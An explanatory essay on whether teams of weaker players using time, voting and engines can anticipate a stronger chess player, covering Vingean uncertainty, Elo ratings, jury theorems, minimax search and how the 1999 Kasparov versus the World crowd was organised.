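# Whether teams of weaker players with time and tools can anticipate a stronger player

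## What it means to anticipate a stronger player

A club chess player facing a grandmaster, a holder of the game's highest title, can predict that the grandmaster will win but has little idea what the grandmaster will play on move twenty. People have tried to make up for this disadvantage in chess, Go and poker by putting many players on the weaker side, giving them days instead of minutes, and letting them use computers. Whether these measures help the weaker side anticipate the stronger player's moves is a separate question from whether they help it avoid losing, but discussions often confuse the two. Writers on artificial intelligence are interested in the answer because people may one day have to deal with machines that plan better than they do.

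### Surer of the result than of the moves

The club player's state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge recalled attempting something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, which the editor John Campbell rejected in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, repeats the anecdote in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. His definition is that as an agent gets smarter than us, we become less confident that we can predict its exact actions and more confident of the outcome those actions lead to.

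Yudkowsky had worked through the chess case earlier, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess what either will do, he can only look for the best move he can find himself, so his guess is the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is instead a prediction that the game will end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. That prediction can fail, which gives the belief some content. Yudkowsky bases it on knowing what Kasparov is trying to do and trusting that he is good at it.

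The essay also compares this to a ride to the airport. A friend drives through a city the passenger doesn't know, and the passenger can't predict a single turn but knows where the car will end up. The analogy is loose because the friend knows the city better but isn't smarter, and a map would let the passenger predict many of the turns. A commenter under the essay raised a similar case, a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, yet anyone can predict the temperature. In chess, by contrast, both players see the whole position, and the weaker one is worse at working out what follows from it. More people, time or hardware could conceivably make up some of that difference.

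Yudkowsky argues that a weaker player could not predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, because anyone who could would play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this argument with two conditions. The domain must be too complicated for perfect play, and the programmers of a superhuman chess program lose the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". In a comment underneath, a reader objected that a person with pencil and paper could, in principle, predict every move by carrying out all of Deep Blue's computations, but conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. The principle therefore leaves open whether weaker players could predict a stronger one's moves with machine aid, or by hand if they had enough time.

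The argument rules out predicting every move a stronger player makes, but a weaker player could still predict most of them. Even a beginner can predict a grandmaster's reply to check with certainty when only one move is legal. A player might predict 55 of a grandmaster's 60 moves and lose because of the other five.

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment on Arbital to explain why the two predictions differ. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 and you give each 5%, you are at least well calibrated, meaning that the things you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks each move at random according to your probabilities. In any given position, you expect the same of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's, but you expect the game as a whole to go very differently.

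The difference is clearest when a move surprises you. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so an unexpected choice suggests that it found something better than the move you thought was best, which is a reason to be less hopeful about winning. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, so you still have good reason to think an unexpected move is poor, and you can be more hopeful. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, uses as an epigraph Yudkowsky's remark that the "creative unpredictability" of intelligence is unlike the noise of a random number generator.

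Because our computing power is limited, we know something about the result of a game that our move-by-move forecasts don't contain. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to the end, so its forecast of the result would add up its forecasts of the moves.

A team that fails to guess its opponent's moves can't conclude from this alone that the opponent is stronger, though. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a program can keep surprising people by searching parts of a problem that they handle badly, even if it is less competent than they are overall.

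### What a rating gap predicts

The confident half of Vingean uncertainty, the forecast of the result, can be put into numbers. Chess players carry an Elo rating, a number for playing strength that goes up and down with their results. The physics professor and chess master Arpad Elo devised the system. The US chess federation's original aim was for an average club player to sit at about 1500; grandmasters usually have 2500 or more. Call the stronger side's rating minus the weaker side's the rating gap, D. The stronger side's expected score is then

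E = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, so the stronger player's expected score, E, is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. For a gap of 400 points, the exponent is -1, 10^(-1) is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or 0.909. The same calculation gives 0.640 for a gap of 100 points, 0.760 for 200 and 0.990 for 800. Each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

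The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a printed table instead of the formula. An older FIDE handbook text, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to such tables, which is true for rating differences of up to a few hundred points.

| Rating gap | Stronger side's expected score (formula) | Same, in FIDE's table | Share of games the weaker side does not lose (formula) |
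|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 64% | 36–72% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 76% | 24–48% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 92% | 9–18% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 100% | 1–2% |

The last column is a range because the expected score doesn't determine how often the players draw. At a rating gap of 200, the weaker side has an expected score of 24 points over 100 games. It could score them with 24 wins and 76 losses, or with 48 draws and 52 losses. Calculating how often the weaker side avoids losing therefore requires the draw rate as well as the rating gap.

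When the rating gap is very large, the table gives the weaker player no chance, while the formula gives a small one. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* considers a grandmaster rated 2650 playing someone rated 1900. The grandmaster's expected score in the table is 100%, so the grandmaster gains no rating points for a win, loses five for a draw and loses ten for a loss. Under the formula, the 1900 player is expected to score about 1.3 game points per 100 games. The formula is probably the better guide to real chances, since statistical tests have found that weaker players win more often than the bell curve behind Elo's original tables implies. For the club player in the opening example, rated 1500 against a grandmaster rated 2500, it gives roughly three points in a thousand games.

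The rating formula does not use individual moves. It forecasts future results from two ratings, which are based on past results. If a team of weaker players starts scoring as though it were 200 points stronger, it has become harder to beat, but the rating can't show whether it has also become better at foreseeing its opponent's play.

### Foreseeing, preparing and surviving

At least three different achievements can pass for "anticipating" a stronger player, and it helps to have a name for each.

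**Exact prediction** is naming in advance the move the opponent then plays. A raw score means little without something to compare it to. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), one reader complained that calibration is too easy to achieve, since someone who gives each of 37 possibilities a 1 in 37 chance is calibrated without knowing anything. Counting correct guesses avoids that problem, but even the opponent's equal would miss some. Another commenter imagined showing Kasparov one position after another and asking for the probabilities of his own moves. Where several moves are about equally good, even Kasparov would presumably divide the probability among them. A fair test therefore compares the weaker side's predictions with an equal's, and the predictability gap is how much worse the weaker side does.

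**Coverage** is the share of the opponent's moves for which the team had a reply prepared, whether or not it expected them. Preparing such replies is feasible in chess, unlike in much of life, because the rules fix the legal moves and a novice can list them. A novice astonished by a grandmaster's move could already see that the move was possible, and is surprised that it turned out to be good. The weakness of coverage as a measure is that a prepared reply may be bad.

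**Holding the result** is drawing or winning, which a side can do without having foreseen anything.

A position with four pieces shows how much these can differ. White, a grandmaster, has a king on f6, a bishop on e4 and a pawn on h5. Black, a beginner, has only a king, in the corner on h8. (The letter gives the column and the number the row.) White wants to get the pawn to h8 and turn it into a queen. White moves next and has 21 legal moves: seven with the king, thirteen with the bishop and one with the pawn.

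The beginner knows one rule, which is to keep the king in the corner or next to it. If a square beside the corner is free, the king moves there and returns on the next turn. White can't force it away. White's bishop moves only on light squares, so it can't attack h8, which is dark. White's king can't guard the corner while Black's king is next to the corner, because kings can't stand on adjacent squares. If the pawn gets to h8 first, Black's king captures it. If White takes away every free square while Black's king is in the corner, the game is a draw by stalemate, because Black has no legal move and is not in check.

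Black would predict White's exact move one time in 21 by guessing blindly. Skill hardly improves on that, because all 21 moves lead to the same draw and nothing about the position makes one stand out. But the rule gives Black a reply to every one of them, so coverage is complete and Black can draw even against the best player in the world.

The example works because the position is simple enough for a beginner to play perfectly. Yudkowsky makes the same point with tic-tac-toe, where even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. The weaker side has no such guarantee at the start of a full game of chess, but it can sometimes steer towards a position where it has one.

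A player can also predict an opponent's next move and still lose. Suppose Black's king is shut in behind its own pawns and White's rook is about to deliver checkmate along the back row. Black can be certain which move is coming but has no way to stop it.

### Numbers, time and tools

Weaker sides have had three kinds of help, often combined. One is having more players, as in a consultation game, where several people discuss and choose the moves of one side. The best-known case is Kasparov's 1999 game against an internet crowd of more than 50,000 people.

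Another aid is time. In correspondence chess, players send their moves by post or online and may have days to think about each one. Tournament games used to offer something similar through adjournment. The player to move wrote down the next move and sealed it in an envelope, and play resumed later, typically the following day. The opponent could study the position overnight without knowing the sealed move. This was almost by definition an exercise in coverage, since the sensible approach was to prepare for every move the player might plausibly have sealed.

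The last is tools. An engine is a program that searches for and evaluates chess moves. A tablebase is a computed table that gives the result of perfect play from every position with up to seven pieces, the current limit. A centaur is one or more humans choosing moves with the help of engines.

These aids may not improve all three measures. A tablebase would give the beginner in the corner a correct reply to anything White might do, but it wouldn't help predict White's move, because it would mark all 21 moves as draws. Similarly, an engine stronger than the opponent finds good replies in a full game but can be a poor guide to what the opponent will play, because it may recommend moves the opponent would never consider.

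When someone reports that a team narrowed the gap to a stronger player, the claim could concern any of the three measures, and the sources rarely specify which. Yudkowsky's argument about Deep Blue concerns exact prediction, while ratings and match scores measure whether a player holds the result. A drawn game therefore doesn't refute the argument, and failing to guess the opponent's moves doesn't mean a team was bound to lose. The game score, the written list of moves, shows whether the team held the result. Finding out what the team foresaw requires a record of what its members wrote down before the opponent moved, and few teams have left one.

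## What numbers, time and tools can add in theory

The simplest way for a team to choose a move is to vote. Whether the vote improves on a single member's judgement depends on the kind of mistakes the members make. The Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical answer to this question in his jury theorem, published in 1785.

### Voting on a move

Condorcet's theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose each voter picks the correct option with the same probability, above one half, and that the voters are independent, so that one voter's mistake is no evidence about anyone else's. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated some examples. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98%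 with 101. If each is right only 51% of the time, the majority is right just 74% of the time even with 1,001 voters.

Chess teams usually have more than two moves to choose from. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, according to Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). List and Goodin proved that the theorem also holds for plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. Each voter only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option. In one of their examples with five options, each voter has a 30% chance of picking the correct one, a 20% chance for each of three wrong ones and a 10% chance for the last. A group of 11 chooses correctly 36% of the time, and a group of 301 does so 98% of the time.

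A team can choose the best move by vote even when most of its members miss it, because the wrong votes are split among many moves. For example, 1,000 players might vote in a position with 30 legal moves, with one in ten finding the best move and the other 900 spreading their votes evenly over the remaining 29. The best move would then win with 100 votes, against about 31 for each of the others.

Now suppose that one of the bad moves is a tempting capture, and 15% of the players choose it. Among 1,000 players, the capture beats the best move by about 150 votes to 100. A larger crowd makes the capture more likely to win. With only 20 voters, the best move would beat the capture by luck about one time in four, but with 1,000 it would do so less than one time in a thousand.

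Chess players tend to make the same mistakes because they learn from the same books and pick up the same habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) emphasises that secret voting doesn't solve this, because two people who have never met can still be wrong for the same reason. It also gives a more realistic theorem, which allows for cases that mislead most voters. Adding voters still helps on the whole, but the evidence limits how accurate even an enormous majority can be. If most players lean towards the better of two moves in 70% of positions and towards the worse one in 30%, a huge crowd will be right 70% of the time. Against a strong opponent the figure might be lower, because the opponent has good reason to steer the game towards positions where the natural move is wrong.

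Copying can produce a shared mistake too. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) analyses a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. Let Δ be the best option's lead over its closest rival among the independent votes. A large crowd is sure to choose correctly, however bad the leader's advice, only if the probability of copying is below Δ/(1 + Δ). In the example with scattered votes, the best move had 10% of the votes and each rival about 3%, so Δ is 0.07 and the limit is about 6.5%. If 65 of the 1,000 players follow a commentator who recommends a bad move, the other 935 cast about 94 votes for the best move and 29 for the bad one, and the 65 followers bring the bad move level at 94.

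Copying this rare would be hard to detect. Karge shows that if the leader is exactly as good as the followers, the correlation between any two voters is the square of the copying probability, or about 0.004 here.

Copying reduces a group's accuracy less when there is no leader to copy. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) models a crowd in which most voters repeatedly adopt the opinion of another member chosen at random, while a few never change their minds. If two of these fixed voters back the right option and one backs the wrong one, an ordinary voter is right two thirds of the time. By the paper's formula, the majority of a very large crowd is then right three quarters of the time. If the voters were equally accurate but independent, the majority would almost certainly be right.

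A team can also give its better players' votes more weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) finds that large crowds are unlikely to satisfy the theorem's conditions by default, but that weighting votes by competence, even imperfectly, can make its conclusion hold. Chess teams can base the weights on player ratings, which most electorates don't have. But weighting doesn't help when strong and weak members choose the same mistaken capture.

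The team could also vote on the opponent's next move. The plurality condition then requires that more members expect the actual move than any other. This is likely for obvious moves, such as recapturing a piece, but unlikely for the moves that make the opponent stronger than the team, since few members would have considered them. Voting should therefore improve exact prediction mostly for obvious moves, where the team needs the least help.

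### Finding the move

A vote can't select a move that nobody has thought of. But a large team also has more people looking. Let p be the probability that one player, working alone, finds the key move in a position. That player misses it with probability 1 - p, and n independent players all miss it with probability (1 - p)^n. The probability that at least one of them finds it is

1 - (1 - p)^n

If p is 0.05, a team of 20 has a 64% chance of finding the move and a team of 50 has a 92% chance. A large enough team will therefore probably find a move that each of its members would almost always miss.

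Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used this formula to reexamine a 1930s experiment in which 21 people working alone and five groups of four tried three classic puzzles. Three of the 21 individuals solved a puzzle about ferrying jealous husbands and their wives across a river. The formula predicts that 46% of groups of four would solve it, and three of the five did. For the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time, the formula predicts 33%, and two of the five groups succeeded. With so few groups, both results are consistent with the formula. The formula doesn't fit the results for the third puzzle, about missionaries and cannibals. None of the 21 individuals solved it, so the formula predicts that no group would, but three of the five did.

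Their explanation was that different members of a group can solve different stages of a puzzle. Suppose there are two stages and each person has a 30% chance of solving each one. An individual solves the whole puzzle 9% of the time. A group of four has a 76% chance of containing someone who can solve the first stage, and the same for the second, so it solves both about 58% of the time. If the four worked separately, at least one of them would solve the whole puzzle only 31% of the time. In chess, one player might suggest a sacrifice without seeing how to continue, and another might find the quiet move that makes it work. Dividing up the problem also seems to help groups estimate quantities. ScienceAlert describes experiments led by Federico Barrera-Lemarchand in which groups that did so were more accurate than groups that pooled their first guesses.

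The formula is also too optimistic because it implies that a big enough team finds everything. The whole team may miss some moves because nobody on it has seen anything like them or would take them seriously. Let q be the probability that the key move is one of these, and let p now be each player's chance of finding it when it isn't. The team's chance becomes (1 - q)(1 - (1 - p)^n), which can never exceed 1 - q.

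| Players | Chance of finding the move, p = 0.05, q = 0 | Same, with q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 20 | 64% | 51% |
| 50 | 92% | 74% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 80% |

When q is 0.2, going from 50 players to 200 adds six percentage points, and adding more players after that adds at most a tiny fraction of a point.

There is probably no sharp line between moves a team can find and moves it can't. Suppose each player has a 10% chance of finding half of the key moves and a 0.1% chance of finding the other half. The average is about 5%, as before, but a team of 50 finds only 52% of the moves instead of 92%. It finds nearly all of the easier half and about 5% of the harder half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports the same pattern when an AI language model makes repeated attempts at mathematics problems. On any one problem, the failure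 rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over all the problems falls much more slowly because the model almost never solves some of them.

A team also gains less from adding players who think similarly. If a team of 50 consisted of five groups of ten, and everyone within a group thought alike, it would have the same 23% chance as a team of five.

Extra time raises p, since a player sees more in an hour than in a minute. But twenty looks by one player help less than one look by each of twenty players, because whatever made the player miss the move the first time is likely to do so again. Experiments have measured how much extra thinking time helps in practice. An engine mainly lowers q, because it considers moves that no member of the team would have looked at, including ugly ones. But the engine has blind spots too, and if everyone on the team uses the same engine,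 they all share them.

### Convincing the rest of the team

If two players out of 50 find the winning move, they will lose the vote unless they can persuade the others. How hard that is depends on what psychologists call demonstrability. A problem is highly demonstrable if people who couldn't solve it would recognise the solution when someone showed it to them. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group size, explains that on such problems "truth wins", meaning that one solver is enough for the group to get the right answer. Lorge and Solomon's formula assumes this, since it counts a group as successful whenever one member can solve the problem.

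In 1986 the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis set out four conditions for demonstrability. The group must agree on a system of ideas for dealing with the problem, and it must have enough information to solve it. Members who can't find the solution must know enough to recognise it. Those who can find it need the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

A forced checkmate in four moves easily meets these conditions. Everyone knows the rules and can see the board. The player who found the mate can ask the others to try any defence and show them how to answer it. Nobody has to take the player's word for it, so the weakest member of the team can overrule the strongest. Having days to decide also helps, because the player needs time to write out the variations and the others need time to look for flaws in them.

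Groups can do much better than individuals on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which a person must work out which of several cards to turn over to check whether a rule is true. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* cites studies in which about 9% of people solved it alone, compared with 50% to 70% of groups that discussed it. A member who has the answer can point to a card the others left out and describe what on its back would break the rule.

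Many good chess moves can't be demonstrated like this. A player might want to give up a bishop for a knight because the resulting pawn structure will favour the team in an endgame 25 moves later. Teammates could play out ten moves and see no benefit. They would have to rely on general principles, such as putting rooks on columns with no pawns. Shannon observed that these principles have only "a kind of statistical validity", and probably all of them have counterexamples. He also quotes the American master Reuben Fine, who called the belief that masters foresee nearly everything "pure fantasy" and advised working out forced variations as they arise. If Fine is right, much of a stronger player's advantage consists of judgements that even that player couldn't prove.

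In such positions a team tends to vote or defer to its highest-rated member. An engine can settle the argument by scoring the position, but the members then accept the engine's move without seeing why it is good.

Votes are more reliable when the voters are independent, but demonstrating a solution requires people to talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that deliberation usually improves individual judgements, though it can also spread misleading evidence or the views of a bad opinion leader. It would be sensible for members to search alone first and then compare what they found, which would keep the benefit of independent searching and still give a member who alone finds the solution a chance to convince the rest.

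### Going a whole game without a miss

A team can be likely to anticipate each of a stronger player's moves but unlikely to anticipate all of them. Suppose the stronger player makes 20 critical moves in a game, and the team has a 95% chance of having a reply ready for each. If the misses are independent, the chance that the team has a reply ready for all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% per move it would be about 82%, and raising it to 90% would require about 99.5% per move.

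This makes large teams more useful than the results for a single move suggest. With p at 0.05 and no ideas beyond the team's reach, 50 players have a 92% chance of finding any one move but only about a 20% chance of finding all 20. With 103 players, the chance of finding all 20 is about 90%. Most of that gain disappears if some ideas are out of reach. If q is 5%, a team of any size has at most a 36% chance of finding all 20.

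Real misses are unlikely to be independent. A team that misunderstands one type of position may miss several moves in one game and none in the next, which makes a game without misses more likely than the calculation implies. A team may also recover from a miss. It can look for an answer once the unexpected move is played, and in a slow game it may have a day or more to find one. The 36% therefore estimates the chance of a game without misses, and the chance of holding the result could be higher or lower.

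### Searching instead of predicting

A team does not need to guess the opponent's reply if it can choose a move that is good against every reply. Shannon described how a machine could do this using the minimax method. The machine scores each of its possible moves by the opponent's reply that would leave the machine worst off, then plays the move with the highest score.

Here is an example with three moves for the team and three replies to each. Each number measures, in pawns, how good the resulting position is for the team.

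| Team's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| B | +9 | -7 | +6 | -7 |
| C | +3 | -1 | +4 | -1 |

The team should play A, which guarantees at least an even position, so the team doesn't need to predict the opponent's reply. If the opponent chooses a weaker reply than the best one, the team ends up better off.

Move B is a trap that wins a lot of material if the opponent misses the second reply and loses a lot otherwise. B has a higher average value than A only if the opponent misses that reply more than 7/13 of the time (about 54%), taking the numbers at face value and assuming that an opponent who misses it plays the third reply. That might be a good bet against a beginner but is a bad one against a much stronger player, so the weaker side loses little by assuming the best reply instead of trying to predict the actual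 one.

In principle this method works for the whole game. Chess has no hidden information and no element of chance, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, as Shannon notes, citing the game theorists von Neumann and Morgenstern. In a drawn position, each side can get at least a draw whatever the other does. A team that could search to the end of the game would never lose a position that could be held, even if it could not predict any of its opponent's moves.

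The number of possible continuations limits how far ahead a team can calculate. With 30 legal moves on each side, one move by each player produces about a thousand possibilities. Shannon estimated that a 40-move chess game has about 10^120 variations, and that a machine examining one every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. Three moves by each player lead to about a billion positions, which a computer checking 100 million per second could examine in ten seconds. Looking a fourth move ahead for each player would take it nearly three hours, and a fifth about four months.

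Programs avoid much of this work with alpha-beta pruning, which the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* describes as skipping branches that would lead to worse results. In the table, once the program has calculated that A guarantees 0 and found that B allows a reply worth -7, it can skip B's third reply, because B is already worse than A. The same goes for C. At its best, pruning lets a program look about twice as far ahead in the same time, but the tree still grows exponentially.

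Dividing the work among many people has a similar limit. To check a plan, the team must consider every reply by the opponent, but it needs only one good answer to each. If the opponent has two legal replies each time, as often happens after a check, a plan ten moves deep has 1,024 lines, which a large team could divide up and finish. With 30 replies each time, it has about 590 trillion. A team of 900 roughly equal analysts could look only two of the opponent's moves further ahead than one analyst could in the same time, since 30 × 30 is 900.

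So the search has to stop somewhere, and the team has to evaluate the positions where it stops. If the position it valued at 0 after move A loses a rook three moves later, the team has made a mistake despite considering every reply. A stronger opponent who sees those three moves will go straight for that position. Evaluating such positions correctly again takes the kind of judgement that is hard to demonstrate.

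Human players search only part of the tree, even a few moves deep. Shannon reports an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a master thinking aloud about a position looked at 16 variations and 44 positions in total. A team that searches this selectively has to predict the opponent again, though less exactly. If it studies only five of the opponent's 30 replies, it doesn't have to guess which of the five is coming, but the real reply must be among them. Shannon warned that a program that selects moves this way must not discard those that merely look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can capture it. Such moves are often very strong, because the capture loses.

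## Kasparov versus the World: how the crowd was organised

In June 1999 Microsoft invited anyone with an internet connection to help play a game of chess against Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player in the world. Kasparov played White, and the World Team chose each of Black's moves by plurality vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, though he said afterwards that he often couldn't tell who was ahead. Several members of the team wrote detailed accounts of how it worked, so we can compare the theory of voting and searching with what a real crowd did.

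### Rules and ratings

Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries, but Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, put the usual turnout per move at about 5,000.

One move by each side took 48 hours. Kasparov had 12 hours to choose his move, and the team's official advisers had another 12 to study it and write their recommendations. Voting then ran for 18 hours, from 3 p.m. to 9 a.m. New York time. The organisers spent the last six hours checking the votes.

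Another world champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet crowd in 1996, and Microsoft hoped advisers would keep this crowd from collapsing as quickly. It recruited four teenagers: Etienne Bacrot (16), Florin Felecan (19), Irina Krush (15) and Elisabeth Pähtz (14). According to Speelman (1999), in *Games*, Kasparov explained at a press conference that none of them was famous enough for the public to follow on name alone. The English grandmaster Daniel King moderated and wrote a commentary on each move but wasn't supposed to recommend moves.

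The official ratings for July 1999 show how far below Kasparov the team's members were. *The Week in Chess 243* (Crowther, 1999) printed the first version of the list, which had Kasparov at 2841. The Independent pointed out that this version left out his win at a tournament in Sarajevo, and ChessBase's *The highest rated players of all time* (2010) gives his final July rating as 2851. Bacrot is the only adviser in Crowther's top 100, which ends at 2589. The table also includes four grandmasters who helped unofficially. Peter Svidler, Konstantin Sakaev and Alexander Khalifman were from a chess school in St Petersburg, and Jonathan Speelman wrote the report in The Independent.

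| Player | Rating | Rating gap to Kasparov | Kasparov's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svidler | 2684 | 167 | 72% |
| Sakaev | 2648 | 203 | 76% |
| Khalifman | 2628 | 223 | 78% |
| Speelman | 2597 | 254 | 81% |
| Bacrot | 2592 | 259 | 82% |
| Felecan, Krush, Pähtz | below 2589 | more than 262 | 82% or more |

Krush became the most important adviser. In a comment on the physicist Michael Nielsen's essay about the game, a chess player called Steven put her 300 to 400 points below Kasparov. At that gap, Kasparov's expected score against her would be 85% to 91%. Steven may have underestimated the gap, since he also put Khalifman only about 150 points below Kasparov when the real difference was 223. If the gap to Krush was 500 points, Kasparov's expected score was 95%. These expected scores are for tournament games, where players have minutes for a move and nobody to consult.

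### From a suggestion to a move

Microsoft provided a public forum where the team could discuss the game, but Marko and Haworth estimate that 90% to 95% of voters saw only the advisers' recommendations. With 5,000 voters, that leaves 250 to 500 who followed the discussion. A core of 10 to 20 did most of the regular analysis. An idea from the forum therefore had little chance of winning a vote unless an adviser recommended it, and Krush was the only adviser who regularly read the forum.

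An idea typically began as a post or an email, and other members then looked for a refutation, often with chess engines. Krush collected the results in an analysis tree, a branching file of possible moves and the best replies to each. SmartChess, the company that sponsored her, published the analysis on its website. She also checked lines with her trainers, the grandmasters Ron Henley and Giorgi Kacheishvili, and exchanged emails with Khalifman. Then she published a recommendation with her reasons, and the crowd voted.

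The tree saved people from analysing the same bad moves again and made good moves easier to demonstrate.

*The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes where many of the moves came from. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and strong chess player, joined the analysis late in the game. On move 10 the team played a queen move that had not appeared in any recorded game. Krush had found it on an old pocket chess set. She showed it to her trainers, posted it on the forum and emailed Pähtz, who also recommended it, and the move won with 53% of the vote. Kasparov called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess".

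Microsoft then asked the advisers to stop coordinating with each other. This kept their recommendations independent, but an adviser who had found a flaw in a move couldn't warn the others before they recommended it. On moves 15 and 16 the four advisers recommended four different moves. Marko and Haworth later listed the advisers' excessive independence among the event's faults.

Speelman suggested the rook move that the team played on move 15. It won 48% of the vote, against 15% for the St Petersburg school's choice. On move 16, Khalifman emailed Krush to correct one of her evaluations, which led her to reconsider a knight move she had neglected. He also proposed the pawn advance on move 18. SmartChess's analysts spent days checking it, and it won by 43% to 35% over a move that the other three advisers recommended. On move 19, Krush and the school had been working on one queen move until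 a flaw was found in the analysis. The team played a different queen move, which won with 35% of the vote, the lowest winning share of the game.

The idea for move 26, another pawn advance, came from a forum member known only as "Yasha", later identified as Yaaqov Vaingorten. Forum members refined it, and Henley spent a night on the variations that worried Krush most. The other three advisers preferred a bishop move. Krush's recommendation won by 42.61% to 42.14%, a margin of about 24 votes if 5,000 people voted. It isn't certain that the majority was right, since Krush considered the advance one of the team's best moves, but the columnist in US Chess' *Kasparov vs. the World* thought it overambitious and preferred the bishop move.

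Volunteers supplied the tools. A group called the Computer Chess Team ran engines on difficult positions, and Robert Hyatt provided a server from which members could download tablebases and his engine, Crafty. Other members built an archive, a program for browsing the analysis and a service for looking up endgames. Marko compiled lists of the most useful forum posts. As the endgame approached, specialists supplied a tablebase at the team's request, covering positions with two queens on each side. Regan wrote a 30-point guide, *World Team Game Strategy From Move 51 On*, to help ordinary players follow the ending and contribute to the analysis.

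Krush credits computers with one of the team's most important discoveries, a quiet pawn move in a variation that Kasparov then avoided. But the engines of 1999 were little help in the queen endgame after move 50, and no tablebase yet covered the seven pieces on the board.

### Following one adviser

Krush's recommendation won all 41 votes from move 10 to move 50. Richard Bean, in *Chess Dispute* (1999), counted 53 votes won by her recommendations in the first 57 moves. The streak somewhat exaggerates her influence, because some moves were forced and on others the advisers agreed. Her influence is clearest on moves 18 and 26, when her recommendation beat those of all three other advisers.

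She also won the vote on move 36 by about 29 votes, with 37.69% for her king move and 37.11% for a pawn move. Bacrot and Felecan had recommended the pawn move, which the forum had found to be losing, and Pähtz recommended a third move. If Pähtz had recommended the pawn move too, the game would probably have ended much sooner. Marko and Haworth, who took part, acknowledge that the team needed "several slices of luck".

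The voters didn't choose among the advisers' moves at random. Brian, whose rating was a little over 1800, said that by move 18 he rarely looked at anyone's suggestions but Krush's because he already knew whose move would win the vote. Another voter told Nielsen that he had expected Kasparov to win easily because he assumed that most people would pick one adviser's move more or less at random. He couldn't see how such a crowd could play better than its best adviser, and his reasoning is sound for a crowd that votes that way.

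In the copying model from the previous section, a leader's bad move can win the vote even if only a small share of voters follow the leader. A large share clearly followed Krush, so the team usually played about as well as her recommendations. This helped when many people had worked on a recommendation for several days, but on move 54 voters followed her into a losing move that Regan had originally suggested, although Bacrot had recommended one that would have drawn.

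### Failures

Many votes were terrible. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves, and Nielsen reports that moves experts considered obviously bad sometimes got as much as 10% of the vote. On move 47, 15% of voters chose a knight retreat that would have lost. None of these votes decided a move, but they could have mattered in a close contest. With 5,000 voters, 2.4% is 120 people, five times the margin on move 26.

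The forum was often unpleasant. In *Kasparov Versus the World*, the second part of her account with Regan, Krush recalls personal insults from about move 10 and accusations that she had stolen other people's ideas. Around move 35 she stopped reading the forum, and the volunteers who maintained the analysis files quit. She returned a few days later, after members organised a petition, but avoided anonymous posts and ignored some members entirely. By move 40 she was reading about 20 people, and by move 50 fewer than a dozen. This made the forum bearable, but fewer people's ideas could reach the voters, and she might now have missed an anonymous suggestion like Yasha's.

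Krush's streak ended on move 51, when a pawn move recommended by Pähtz beat her king move by 38% to 34%. A forum member using the name Jose Unodos claimed to have swung the result by voting repeatedly from different email addresses. Microsoft said this was impossible. On move 53 another member, Martin Sims, tested the system by voting about 250 times for a move that gave away the queen, and the move received 5% of the vote. The margin on move 51 was about 200 votes, so one person could have produced it, but nobody has proved this happened. The US Chess column mentions that Krush posted her recommendation late, which may instead explain the result. She also lost the vote on move 52, when Felecan and Pähtz agreed on a different move. Tablebases later showed that the team could still have drawn after both votes.

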